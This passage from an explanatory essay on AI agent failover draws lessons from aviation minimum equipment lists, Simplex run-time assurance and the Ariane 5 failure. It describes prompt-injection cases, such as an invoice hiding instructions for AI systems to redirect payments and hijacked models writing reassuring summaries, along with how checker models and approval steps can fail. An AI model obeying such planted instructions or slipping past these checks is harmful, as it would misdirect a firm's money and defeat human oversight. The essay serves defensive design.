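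With ordinary preparation, stopping does little harm in the first two cases. In the database task, it does little harm only if the company keeps the old database complete and in use until the agent has finished and someone has checked the result. A company that replaces the old records as the agent works saves some storage but may go hours without a safe point to stop.

Turning the agent off is not a safe state for the clinic, because the service has to continue in some form without the model. A simple program could immediately tell patients that replies will be slow and give them an emergency number, then forward every message to a nurse. But if 200 messages arrive each hour and the nurse can read 30, the backlog grows by 170 an hour, and a message about chest pain may be near the end of it. Waymo's remote staff had the same problem. NATS could reduce its workload by holding planes on the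 ground, but a clinic can't ask patients with urgent symptoms to wait. It could move routine requests, such as repeat prescriptions, to the next working day and call in more nurses for the rest.

Containing a cyberattack is harder still, because the intruder can keep working while the agent is stopped. Disconnecting the affected machines may be safe for an office network, but in a hospital it could cut off equipment that patients need. If a firm can't name a safe state for such a task, or staff who can take over in time, it needs a tested way to keep the essential part running before giving the task to an agent.

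## Continuing with fewer permissions: lessons from minimum equipment lists

Airlines keep an essential service running on imperfect equipment every day. Parts break far from the nearest spare, but many have duplicates or matter only in certain weather. A minimum equipment list names the items that may be out of service for a flight, with conditions and time limits. The airline sets these conditions and limits before anything breaks, so nobody has to work them out at the gate while passengers wait. A firm could write a similar list of the tools its agent may use on a backup model.

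### How an airliner may fly with broken equipment

The master list covers an aircraft model, and the manufacturer helps prepare it for the regulator's approval. Each airline then writes its own list, which must be at least as strict as the master list and also needs approval from the airline's regulator. For example, the US master list for the Airbus A320 lets the plane fly at night with one of its two landing lights broken if the taxi and takeoff lights work. The plane may fly only by day if both are broken.

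Anything that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work. This protects against oversights, because if an item left off by mistake breaks, the plane stays on the ground until someone repairs it.

An entry can also require operating procedures for the crew or maintenance procedures for mechanics. *Report A-032/2008* (2011), by Spain's air accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, describes the minimum equipment list of Spanair, a former Spanish airline. Spanair's planes could fly with a broken heater on an outside temperature sensor if they avoided icing conditions and mechanics repaired the heater within ten days. The master list had a more demanding entry for the parking-brake indicator. Before a plane could fly with a broken indicator, mechanics had to carry out a set procedure, and both the anti-skid system and the takeoff warning had to work.

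The FAA and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, use the same four repair categories:

| Category | Time limit for the repair, not counting the day of discovery |
|---|---|
| A | Whatever the entry specifies |
| B | 3 calendar days |
| C | 10 calendar days |
| D | 120 calendar days |

The US rule, *§ 91.213 Inoperative instruments and equipment* in Title 14 of the eCFR, lets a plane take off with broken equipment if it has an approved list and carries a letter authorizing the list's use. The records available to the pilot must describe what is broken, and the flight must meet every condition on the list. The list can't include equipment that the plane's certification requires and that is essential for safety in all conditions, or equipment that a safety directive requires to be working. Some small aircraft may fly without a list, but someone must disable the broken item and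 label it "Inoperative", and a qualified pilot or mechanic must judge that it isn't a hazard. The FAA has said in a legal interpretation that the rules don't let these aircraft fly indefinitely with broken equipment.

Legally, the list and the letter together count as a supplemental type certificate, the approval for a change to an aircraft's design. A plane with a broken part is therefore a modified plane that the regulator has approved. By the same reasoning, an agent on its backup model is a different system from the one the firm tested, and it needs its own approval.

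Two faults that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. If an A320 has one broken landing light and one broken taxi light, it no longer meets the condition for flying at night with the broken landing light. A list can't cover every such combination, so the airline and crew also have to consider how the faults interact. CIAIAC cites European guidance that mechanics should assess combinations of defects as well as single ones.

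A minimum equipment list applies to the decision to depart. If a landing light fails over the Atlantic, the crew follow the in-flight fault procedures and consult the list again before the next departure. The standard is stricter on the ground because staying there is safe.

### Limiting the time spent without a spare

Engineers use a method called time-limited dispatch to calculate how long repairs to electronic engine controls can wait. SAE's *Guidelines for Time-Limited-Dispatch (TLD) Analysis for Electronic Engine Control Systems* (2018) describes it as letting a fault-tolerant system run for a predetermined time with faults in its redundant parts.

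Prescott and Andrews (2006) explain the origin of time-limited dispatch in *A comparison of modelling approaches for the time-limited dispatch (TLD) of aircraft*. Electronic engine controls have two channels, so the engine can keep running if one fails. Cautious early rules limited departures with faults in these channels. Delays and cancellations then rose, even though the new controls were more reliable than the mechanical ones they replaced. A system with more spares has more parts that can break, so if every fault grounds the plane, adding spares grounds it more often.

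Time-limited dispatch instead sets two limits on how often an engine loses thrust control. The average over time may not exceed 10 events per million flight hours, and a plane may not depart with faults that raise the rate above 100. Faults that raise the rate to 75 or less get a long repair interval, and those that raise it to between 75 and 100 get a short one. A plane may therefore fly for a while at up to ten times the average limit, provided this happens rarely enough to keep the average within its limit.

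To find the average, engineers multiply the failure rate in each state by the share of time the system spends in it, then add the results:

average rate = *m* + *u* + Σ *t*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

Here *m* is the rate of failures from mechanical faults, *u* is the rate from undetected electronic faults, *t*ᵢ is the share of time in state *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the failure rate in that state. For a state with a known fault, *t*ᵢ is roughly the rate at which the fault occurs multiplied by the time allowed for repair.

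Suppose, with invented numbers, that *m* and *u* add up to 4 per million hours. The healthy system adds 2, and a system with one dead channel adds 50. A channel dies 200 times per million hours, and the airline has 500 hours to repair it. The system then spends 0.0002 × 500 = 10% of its time with one channel, and the average is

4 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 10.8,

which is over the limit. If the airline has only 250 hours, the share falls to 5% and the average to 8.4. The failure rate with a dead channel is still 50, but the plane spends half as long in that state.

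Two faults that would each allow a plane to fly for a long interval before repair can together allow only a short one. When the short interval runs out, mechanics may repair just one fault, and the plane can then keep flying for the rest of the other's long interval.

The calculation also depends on when the clock starts. It starts at once if the system reports the fault, but if only inspections reveal it, engineers assume the fault began halfway between the last two inspections. Prescott and Andrews point out that a fault may then last up to twice the intended interval. A failover that nobody notices has the same problem, so the agent's software should record the time of the switch and start the clock automatically.

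The invoice agent's 2.2% average risk with GPT-5.6 Luna as its backup is also weighted by time. Limiting how long the backup can run helps keep that average low, but does much less against an attacker who can force a switch to it. An agent therefore also needs an equivalent of the limit of 100, a level of risk that no permitted state may exceed, however briefly. If the backup exceeds that level with full permissions, the firm has to remove some of them.

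### Spanair flight 5022

On August 20, 2008, a Spanair MD-82 was about to take off from Madrid for Gran Canaria when the crew noticed a very high reading from the outside temperature sensor. The sensor's heater, which should run only in flight, was on. The crew returned to the parking area, where technicians consulted the minimum equipment list, cut the heater's power by opening a circuit breaker and deferred the repair. Ice was unlikely on such a hot afternoon.

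The plane took off at 2:24 p.m. without its flaps and slats extended. These wing surfaces provide extra lift at low speed, and without that lift the plane stalled and crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The crew had not set them and had missed the mistake in several checks, and the takeoff warning that should have sounded did not.

The heater and the warning share a relay that signals whether the plane is on the ground, where the heater should stay off and the warning should stay active. If the relay wrongly signals that the plane is flying, the heater can come on and the warning can stop working. US investigators reproduced this on a similar plane by disconnecting the relay's power. The warning failed, and the only abnormal reading in the cockpit was a high sensor temperature. Maintenance records linked about 80% of reported cases of heating on the ground to this relay.

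But the relay from the wreck didn't confirm the theory. The contacts that control the heater had fused together at some point, which would explain the heating, but in tests, fused contacts didn't affect the separate contacts for the warning. A dead coil or a loss of power could have disabled both systems, but the coil worked when investigators tested it, and other equipment on the same supply had apparently worked normally. They couldn't examine much of the wiring or the throttle switches because the crash and fire had destroyed them. CIAIAC concluded that the link between the heater and the warning "could not be reliably established", and it never found out why the warning failed. The deferred fault may have been a symptom of the problem that stopped the warning from working, or the two may have been unrelated.

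COPAC, Spain's professional association of airline pilots, disputes the report itself. Its review, *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012), argues that the report fails to meet the purpose of an accident investigation and that parts of it lead readers to misinterpret its conclusions.

Repairing the heater might not have saved the flight, because the warning could still have been broken. Testing the warning would have given the crew a better chance. Spanair tested it only before the first flight of each day. In 1987, after a crash in Detroit in which the warning also failed, the manufacturer had recommended testing it before every flight. The list's entry for the heater didn't call for a test, though the entry for the parking-brake indicator did. In October 2008, EASA made the test compulsory before every flight, and CIAIAC later asked the FAA to add the test to the entries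 for the sensor and its heater.

Opening the circuit breaker for the deferral also cut power to a system that calculates engine thrust, which left the first officer unsure whether the automatic throttle would work on takeoff. According to CIAIAC, this uncertainty distracted the first officer from other duties.

The authorities even disagreed about whether the heater entry applied. The FAA, Boeing and Spain's regulator considered a heater that produced heat to be working, even if it came on at the wrong time, while CIAIAC considered it broken. They also disagreed about whether mechanics should find the cause of a fault before using the list. Spain's regulator thought they should, but EASA saw no clear benefit.

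For an agent, the loss of the primary model may similarly be a sign of a larger failure. If the injection filter runs at the same provider or behind the same gateway, the outage may have disabled it too. Before continuing, the firm should test every protection that shares a component with whatever failed, though it doesn't need to diagnose the outage first. The list should also specify whether it applies when the primary model still answers but behaves strangely.

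### Permissions that depend on the model

Claude Code already ties some permissions to the model. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes. In manual mode, the agent can read files freely but needs the user's approval for most edits, commands and network access. In auto mode, a second model checks actions in the user's place. Auto mode works only with supported models, which on Anthropic's own API are Opus 4.6 or later, Sonnet 4.6 or later, and the Fable models. As with a minimum equipment list, the permission covers only what is listed, so a session due to start in auto mode with any other model starts in manual mode instead.

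This rule covers the start of a session. Anthropic's guide to the modes doesn't cover a mid-session failover to an unsupported model, which could easily happen. On Amazon Bedrock, "sonnet" in a fallback chain means Sonnet 4.5, which auto mode doesn't support on any platform. A team that uses auto mode there should force a failover in a trial run and check which permissions the backup gets.

The checking model, normally Sonnet 5 whichever model the agent runs on, can also be unavailable. If the first check of a session fails for that reason, the session's own model takes over, or an Opus model does if the agent runs on Fable. That choice stays fixed for the session. A model that checks its own actions may miss the same problems it missed when choosing them, although Claude Code reduces this risk by hiding the contents of files and web pages from the checker.

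Auto mode fails closed, so Claude Code denies an action if the checker returns no usable verdict. This can happen if the checker's reply is garbled or a separate safety system refuses its request. If the checker itself blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. An unattended run has nobody to ask, so the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working. Claude Code is more lenient if a safety system refuses the review of a subagent's finished work. It still delivers the work, with a warning that it is unreviewed and untrusted.

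For an unattended agent, Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode is closest to a minimum equipment list. The agent can use tools that someone approved in advance and harmless read-only commands, and Claude Code denies everything that would otherwise need a person's approval.

Software should enforce the restrictions on the backup. Auto mode follows limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but may stop applying them if compaction removes the message. A deny rule in the settings applies in every mode. A prompt that tells the backup not to pay anyone has a further weakness, because it works only if the backup resists contrary instructions, and whether it will is in doubt.

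The backup usually logs in with the same credentials as the primary, so the bank can't tell them apart. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions an agent is authorized to take. The payment tool should therefore check which model sent a request before acting on it.

### Deciding what to remove

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to choose which permissions to remove. It lists three properties of an agent:

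- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

Until models can reliably resist prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to do at most two of these three things in one session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. If the task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or they must be checked in some other reliable way.

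The invoice agent has all three, because it reads mail from strangers, uses supplier records and sends money. Under Meta's rule, it shouldn't pay anything without supervision, even on its primary model. The firm exempted the primary model because of its record, but should apply the rule when the agent switches to the backup.

Without the private data, the backup couldn't match invoices to orders. The firm could instead remove the untrustworthy input by giving the backup only invoices that the primary has already checked, reduced to a supplier number and an amount. The backup would need a new session, because the primary's conversation would include any instruction planted in a PDF that the primary had read.

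The remaining choice is to stop the backup from changing anything, which works even mid-conversation. The restriction has to cover supplier records as well as payments, because a false account number entered by the backup would still be there after the primary model returns.

Meta notes that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, so the firm needs its accounting checks as well.

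### A sample list for the invoice agent

The list below is for one exact version of one backup model. Another backup would need its own list and a separate decision about whether to include it in the chain. The time limits are examples.

| Tool | Condition on the backup | Extra procedure | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read new invoices | Injection filter is working | Software logs every message the backup opens | 3 days |
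| Search older mail | Blocked | Staff look up old messages | Until the primary returns |
| Match invoices to orders | Order database is available | Software checks for duplicates and unusual amounts | 3 days |
| Draft payments | Supplier and bank account are already on file | Software fills in the account number, and a person releases the payment | 3 days |
| Release payments | Blocked at every amount | A person releases them | Until the primary returns |
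| Change supplier records | Blocked | Staff confirm changes by calling a number already on file | Until the primary returns |
| Email suppliers | Only a standard notice of late payment, to an address on file | Software sends at most one per supplier | 1 day |

The firm blocks searches of older mail because that mail may contain planted instructions. When the time limit on a tool runs out, the backup loses that tool, and a named manager has to decide whether to extend the limit. Without this rule, a temporary arrangement could become permanent just because it causes no visible trouble.

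The list deliberately omits the payment log, the payment lock, the screen for releasing payments and the alert to staff. If any of them fails, the agent stops. The backup also cannot use any tool the firm adds later until someone writes an entry for it.

On the Friday of the outage, the payment order for invoice 35 is already with the bank. This is like a fault in flight, so the stop procedure handles it and the list doesn't yet apply. The other 25 invoices are like planes at the gate, so the agent may start on them only if the list allows it.

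The software should test the protections before the backup starts work. It can use the backup's permissions to attempt a one-euro payment to a test account and confirm that the payment tool refuses it. It can also pass a harmless planted instruction through the injection filter and confirm that the filter catches it. These tests take seconds, and the software should run them at every failover because a protection may have stopped working since the last test.

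The firm also has to plan for combinations of failures and absences. If the filter fails while the backup is running, the backup can no longer read new invoices, but it can finish matching those it read earlier. If the only person who can release payments goes home, drafting more achieves little, so the agent should stop and raise the alarm about anything urgent.

### When people approve without reading

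Restricting the backup model means people must approve more of its actions, and people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. Meta concedes that its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. Anthropic recommends auto mode partly to reduce "prompt fatigue".

Aviation gives good reason to take this seriously. The Spanair crew had several chances to notice that the flaps weren't set. They did a final check without confirming the flaps' actual position, and CIAIAC thinks the first officer may have seen what he expected to see. Observers on ordinary flights record an average of 1.85 deviations from procedure per flight, even though pilots train extensively and know that lives are at stake. A clerk who releases payments at six on a Friday evening is unlikely to be more careful.

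The objection is strongest against a system that responds to a weaker model by asking for approval of every action, as Claude Code's manual mode nearly does. The sample list mostly blocks tools instead, which takes nobody's attention, and it requires approval only for drafted payments.

The firm can reduce those requests further. Suppose 15 of the 25 remaining invoices aren't due until the following week and can wait. The backup drafts payments for the other ten. For eight of them, the software finds that the supplier, account number and amount match the firm's records, so it puts them on one page for a single approval. It shows the other two separately, each with the specific problem it found, such as an amount 40% above the order, so the clerk has three decisions to make.

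The clerk should see the account number and amount from the payment order itself, next to the firm's own records. A summary from the backup model can't replace these, because a hijacked model can write a reassuring summary, as happened in the public competition on prompt injection.

A firm can also test whether its approvers are paying attention. The software can occasionally add a fake draft with an obvious error and cancel it if someone approves it. If the clerk misses several, the approval step isn't protecting the firm, and the firm should allow fewer payments while the backup model is running.

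A reviewer can carefully approve only so many drafts a day. At three minutes each, 25 drafts take an hour and a quarter, and 500 take 25 hours. A firm that pays 500 invoices a day should have the backup model draft only the urgent ones and hold the rest until the primary model returns.

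## Simple, well-tested backups in place of smaller models

Under the sample list, a weaker model keeps working, with filters, approvals and time limits. The firm would need fewer of these safeguards if its backup weren't a language model. Control engineers often pair a complex controller with a backup that does less but that they have checked far more thoroughly. This design is called the Simplex architecture.

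### How Simplex works

The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed "using simplicity to control complexity" in a paper that also questioned whether diverse software is more robust (Sha 2001, the usual reference for Simplex). In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program always sorts correctly, but can't prove it for a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the job, so the list always comes out sorted, however bad the fast program is.

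There is often no quick test of whether a controller's output, such as a steering command, is correct, so Simplex checks where the command would leave the system. The complex controller runs as long as the system stays in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring it to safety. A monitor watches the state, and a switching condition determines when the simple controller takes over.

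*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a car approaching a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The set of states a controller can recover from is therefore smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong.

Suppose a learned program drives the car and the simple controller only brakes. The car's stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed and *a* is its braking deceleration. At 20 meters per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 meters per second every second, the car needs 40 meters to stop.

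The monitor can't wait until the wall is 40 meters away, because the car moves between checks. If the monitor checks every half second, and the driving program can accelerate by up to 2 meters per second every second, a car traveling at 20 meters per second could cover 10.25 meters before the next check and reach 21 meters per second. It would then need another 44.1 meters to stop, so the monitor must brake if the wall is closer than about 54.4 meters. At 60 meters the driving program keeps control. The monitor brakes at 50 meters, even though the car could still stop easily, because half a second later it might not be able to.

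Engineers can replace the driving program without repeating the calculation, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the program works. It holds only if the brakes work and the figures for speed and distance are correct. Sha wants engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the design allows for.

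Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex and gives the best performance. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the plane in conditions that the older laws can handle.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call the broader approach run-time assurance. The complex controller can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, an automatic system detected that the plane was about to hit the ground, leveled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

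ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out the approach for aircraft, mainly drones. It covers complex functions, including machine learning, that haven't gone through aviation's usual design checks. The designer sets bounds that the aircraft must never cross, like the wall, and a trigger threshold inside them, like the 54.4 meters. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor switches control to a recovery function. This may bring the aircraft back within the threshold, after which the complex function can resume. Or it may hold the aircraft safely between the threshold and the bounds.

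The recovery function may use only data that a separate component has checked, and it must be ready when the monitor selects it. Under the standard, designers may use the system only where the monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it. ASTM warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function, and against frequent switching back and forth.

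### How a fallback chain differs

A Simplex backup does less than the primary, and engineers trust it more. Teaching slides from the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* label it "highly reliable, but lower performance". As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, the backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, not do the same job as the primary. A smaller language model also performs worse than the primary, but nobody has verified it, and it may be easier to hijack.

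The triggers also differ, since a Simplex monitor switches to the simple controller while it can still recover the system, but an outage can interrupt an agent at any moment. To get the same protection, the firm has to keep its agent in a recoverable state at all times, as Boeing does with the 777. The invoice agent's checkpoints do this, because a simple program can use them to resolve invoice 35 even if the model never comes back.

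This kind of backup also gives attackers less reason to force a failover. If the backup is a fixed program that ignores the text of emails, forcing the switch mostly slows the service.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

A backup as good as the primary can still be useless if both contain the same mistake. On June 4, 1996, Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. It had two units for measuring its motion, one active and one running alongside as a backup, with identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both shut down within about a twentieth of a second of each other, the backup first.

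Both units had tried to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can't hold values above 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, where the number never got that large, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times as fast. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it had allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown, and engineers had kept it on Ariane 5 to avoid changing the software.

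The specification required a unit to report any software error and shut down. The active unit therefore sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The engine nozzles then swung hard to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably fine, but not after a design error that both units share. The inquiry board noted that the rule had switched off two healthy units, and it blamed a culture of planning only for random hardware failures. (The UK air traffic system and its backup later failed together in much the same way.) The board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimate, and that engineers confine an error to the task that caused it where they can. If the error had stopped only the unneeded calculation, the rocket would presumably have flown on.

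The accident also complicates the advice to use old, proven software as a backup, because a good record is little evidence of how software will behave in conditions it has never run in. The 747's control laws and Ariane 4's software both had good records, but nobody had tested the Ariane 4 software on Ariane 5's trajectory. The board found that such a test would have exposed the fault.

An agent whose backup is the same model hosted by another provider has the same weakness as the rocket. If an oddly formatted invoice makes the primary model misread an amount, the backup will probably misread it too.

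### How far language models share failures

Engineers usually guard against shared design faults by using diverse designs. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating mission-critical engineering, cites the nuclear industry's experience with digital controls. The main common-cause concern there is software faults shared by every identical copy, and diverse designs are the established defense. But separate teams working from the same specification tend to make some of the same mistakes.

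Models from one provider may share servers, accounts and legal restrictions, so one event can make several unavailable at once, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A second provider reduces that risk but helps less with errors in the models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For two closely related Llama models, the figure was 97%. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture and between more accurate models, so diversity may become harder to find as models improve.

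Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In one set of measurements, based on verdicts read from each model's internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

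Those correlations can show what happens when an agent retries a failed task on its backup. Suppose the primary accepts 5% of fake invoices and the backup accepts 10%. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same fake 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, that rises to about 2.9%, so the backup accepts 57% of the fakes that got past the primary. A backup from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, still accepts 44% of them. A backup that accepts only 5% of all fakes, with the correlation still at 0.36, accepts 39% of them. In this example, choosing a more accurate backup helps more than choosing one from another family.

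In an outage, the primary model hasn't processed the invoice, so only the backup's error rate matters. The correlation between the two models' errors matters if the software switches because the primary made an error, or if one model checks the other's work.

Deliberate attacks can also work on several models. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested whether malicious web pages optimized against a small Qwen model would also work on agents using Google's Gemma and another model, Muse-Glimmer. The pages were reused unchanged, and each had hijacked Qwen in at least two of three runs. The attacks succeeded between 80% and 97% of the time, depending on the model, the type of agent and the defense.

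Other evidence suggests that attacks do not always carry over between models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks optimized on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. This fits the public competition, in which Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks carried over easily from robust models to weaker ones but rarely the other way. An agent that fails over to a weaker model is switching in the direction in which attacks carry over easily. A backup from a different provider therefore protects well against outages but much less well against planted instructions.

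### A backup for an agent without a language model

Unlike another language model, a fixed program can't follow instructions hidden in an invoice, because it never interprets the text. Suppose six of the firm's ten urgent invoices arrive as structured electronic files. A simple program can read the supplier number, order number and amount from fixed fields, and take the bank account from the firm's own records. It pays an invoice only if the amount matches the order, the warehouse has confirmed delivery and no earlier payment exists. The other four invoices go to a person.

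The firm blocked its backup model from releasing payments of any size. It could reasonably let this program release small payments, because the firm can test each rule and knows what the program will do with an invoice that breaks a rule.

Other agents can use equally plain backups:

| Backup | Example | What the firm can check in advance | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Pay an electronic invoice that matches an order and a delivery | Each rule, with valid and invalid invoices | Handle an unfamiliar format |
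| Read-only lookup | Show a supplier whether the firm has paid its invoice | Each supplier sees only its own invoices | Settle a dispute |
| Prepared reply | Warn patients of delays and give an emergency number | Every patient gets the message | Answer the patient's question |
| Queue for people | Pass unfinished tasks to staff | No task disappears | Shorten the wait |

The solar telescope's fallback chain includes a rule-based program, but the builders placed it after a smaller model they hadn't yet benchmarked. Under Simplex, the rule-based program would come before the smaller model for anything that affects safety.

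Fixed programs go out of date if nobody uses them. For example, the bank changes a file format, and the firm discovers only during an outage that the program no longer works. The best protection is probably to run the program every day. If it always pays the simple invoices and the language model handles only the rest, the firm tests its backup constantly and an outage affects fewer invoices.

The same rules can check the primary model's work, much as Sha's system checks the fast sorting program. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from language models, the model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator decides whether it is eligible and records the first check the action fails. The benchmark borrows this separation from Simplex but does not claim Simplex's formal guarantees.

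If the checks are good enough, the firm could change models without approving the whole agent again. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this the main attraction of such designs, but warns that a widely used way of certifying them breaks the separation between the checks and the model. An invoice agent with permission to edit supplier records could also break it, because a hijacked model could change the record from which the program takes the "trusted" account number. The firm has to prevent the model from editing those records at all times, not only after a failover.

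### Where Simplex doesn't fit

Many agents do work that no simple program can do. If an agent is negotiating a contract or looking for the cause of a software bug, a Simplex-style backup can only stop the task in an orderly way, by saving the work and putting it in a queue.

Language tasks also lack a clear recoverable region. The car's monitor can calculate a stopping distance, but no formula measures how close an email is to losing a customer. Sending an email also turns a harmless draft into an irreversible message in one step, so a monitor has no earlier threshold at which to intervene. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes checks on changes that agents make to cloud systems, acknowledges that software can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but that any judgment about whether a change makes sense remains probabilistic. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in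 AI Agents* (2026) considers it an open question how to adapt ideas like Simplex to agents whose failures come from faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware.

A firm can sometimes create a recoverable region by adding a delay. Suppose it holds every payment for 24 hours, staff review the held payments every 12 hours, and checking and cancelling take up to two hours. Staff can then cancel any mistake they notice within 14 hours of the hold starting, before the money leaves. If nobody works on Saturday, a payment from Friday evening leaves before anyone has reviewed it, so the software should extend the hold until Monday. The delay doesn't help with fraud that staff fail to notice, or with urgent tasks like answering a patient with chest pain.

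A simple program isn't always the safer backup. At the clinic, a keyword filter would find "chest pain" but miss a patient who writes that it feels as if someone is sitting on her. A small language model would probably catch that. The clinic could let the model move messages up the queue but never down or out of it. The fixed program would still send every patient the emergency number and pass every message to the nurse. A planted instruction could then push an unimportant message to the front and delay others, but it couldn't remove a message or stop the emergency number from going out.

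## Changing models in the middle of a task

If no fixed program can do the work, another language model has to take over, often partway through a task. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the agent's software sends it the whole conversation at every step. To change models, the software only has to send the next request to a different one. But the conversation doesn't include all the information the primary had, and parts of it can mislead the backup.

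### What the backup inherits

When the primary model fails on Friday afternoon, the software sends the backup the task's instructions, the list of tools, the emails and PDFs the primary opened, the results of its tool calls and its visible replies. Files, drafts and supplier records stay as the primary left them.

The backup usually doesn't get the primary's private reasoning. Bricken and colleagues warn that a request to one model will fail if it includes another model's reasoning blocks, so developers who write their own code to retry requests blocked for safety have to remove them. If the primary had worked out that one supplier's totals look odd because the supplier deducts old credit notes, but never wrote this in a reply, the backup has to work it out again. *Handoff Debt* (2026) uses the term "handoff debt" for the extra work, such as repeating checks and rereading files, that a successor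 does because the handover included too little information.

If a classifier stops Fable 5 in mid-sentence, Anthropic's API can keep the text already written, mark where it ends and have the backup continue from there. But software can't parse half a tool call, so developers who handle the fallback themselves should discard the fragment. Software that tried to repair a half-written payment order for €4,800 might send €48.

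Instructions written for the primary model may not suit the backup. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes software that writes a different prompt for each family of models, and warns that when a model is behind a gateway, its name can cause the software to choose the wrong prompt. The prompt in its own software included instructions to use two tools that weren't in the tool list sent with the request, though the model may have been able to load them. Reducing the backup's permissions can create the same mismatch, because the old prompt still includes instructions to pay invoices. tianpan.co's *The Fallback Model You Never Load-Tested* adds that parsers and injection filters tuned to the primary's output may fail on the backup's. That is a practitioner's opinion without measurements, but forcing a failover in a trial run would be an easy way to test it.

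At launch, Anthropic gave a discount to developers who re-sent a blocked request to the backup model, Opus 4.8, within five minutes and with the same instructions, messages and tools. They paid a tenth of the normal input price for the part of the request Anthropic had already stored. A firm that removed the payment tool from the backup's list would have lost this discount. It could have kept the discount by leaving the tool on the list and programming it to reject the backup's requests.

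After a safety block, Anthropic's API can send later turns straight to the backup model. Those turns carry no switch marker because no switch happens within them, so counting markers could show one turn on the backup when there were 20. The usage record shows which model answered each turn. Subagents switch separately, so a main agent still on the primary model may receive work that a subagent did on the backup. The software should label that work with the name of the model that produced it.

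### The payment the bank hasn't confirmed

The conversation shows that the primary sent an order for invoice 35, but not whether the bank carried it out. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested the effect of resending such actions after crashing an agent's software at chosen points while it was adding alerts, updating tickets and changing the status of cases in a test database. In three simpler designs, the action took effect twice in 117 of 200 trials. This never happened in the full design, which recorded each action before sending it, gave it an identifier that the database recognized, and checked the database after a crash.

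When Xu turned off the check that runs after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the action had gone through just before the crash, the software failed to detect that it had. Without this check, an invoice agent wouldn't pay the supplier twice, but it couldn't tell the supplier whether the money was on its way.

The full design ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one, which hardly matters for 60 invoices. A bigger limitation is that Xu replayed recorded model outputs, so the repeated action was always identical. A backup model might describe the same payment differently, so the invoice agent has this protection only if it takes its payment references from the invoices.

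### Instructions the primary read and ignored

Suppose invoice 12, which the primary model paid correctly, contained hidden instructions for AI systems to send all later payments to a new account. The primary model did not follow them, but they are still in the conversation, so the backup model receives them with its first request.

The conversation may not show that the primary model rejected the planted instruction. The primary may have identified the fraud in its private reasoning, which the software has since removed, or it may have continued with the invoice without comment. The backup must therefore evaluate the instruction again, and it may be less able to resist it. It also receives every planted instruction in the history at once. If it has a 10% chance of following each one, independently of the others, and the history contains five, the chance that it follows at least one is 1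 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

An injection filter may not help if it inspects emails and files only as they arrive. The software should filter the old material again before the backup sees it, or start the backup in a new conversation. Planted instructions may still reach the new conversation. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) describes instructions that survive in an agent's memory, files or databases and enter a later session. For example, if the primary copied the text of invoice 12 into the supplier's notes, the backup can read it there.

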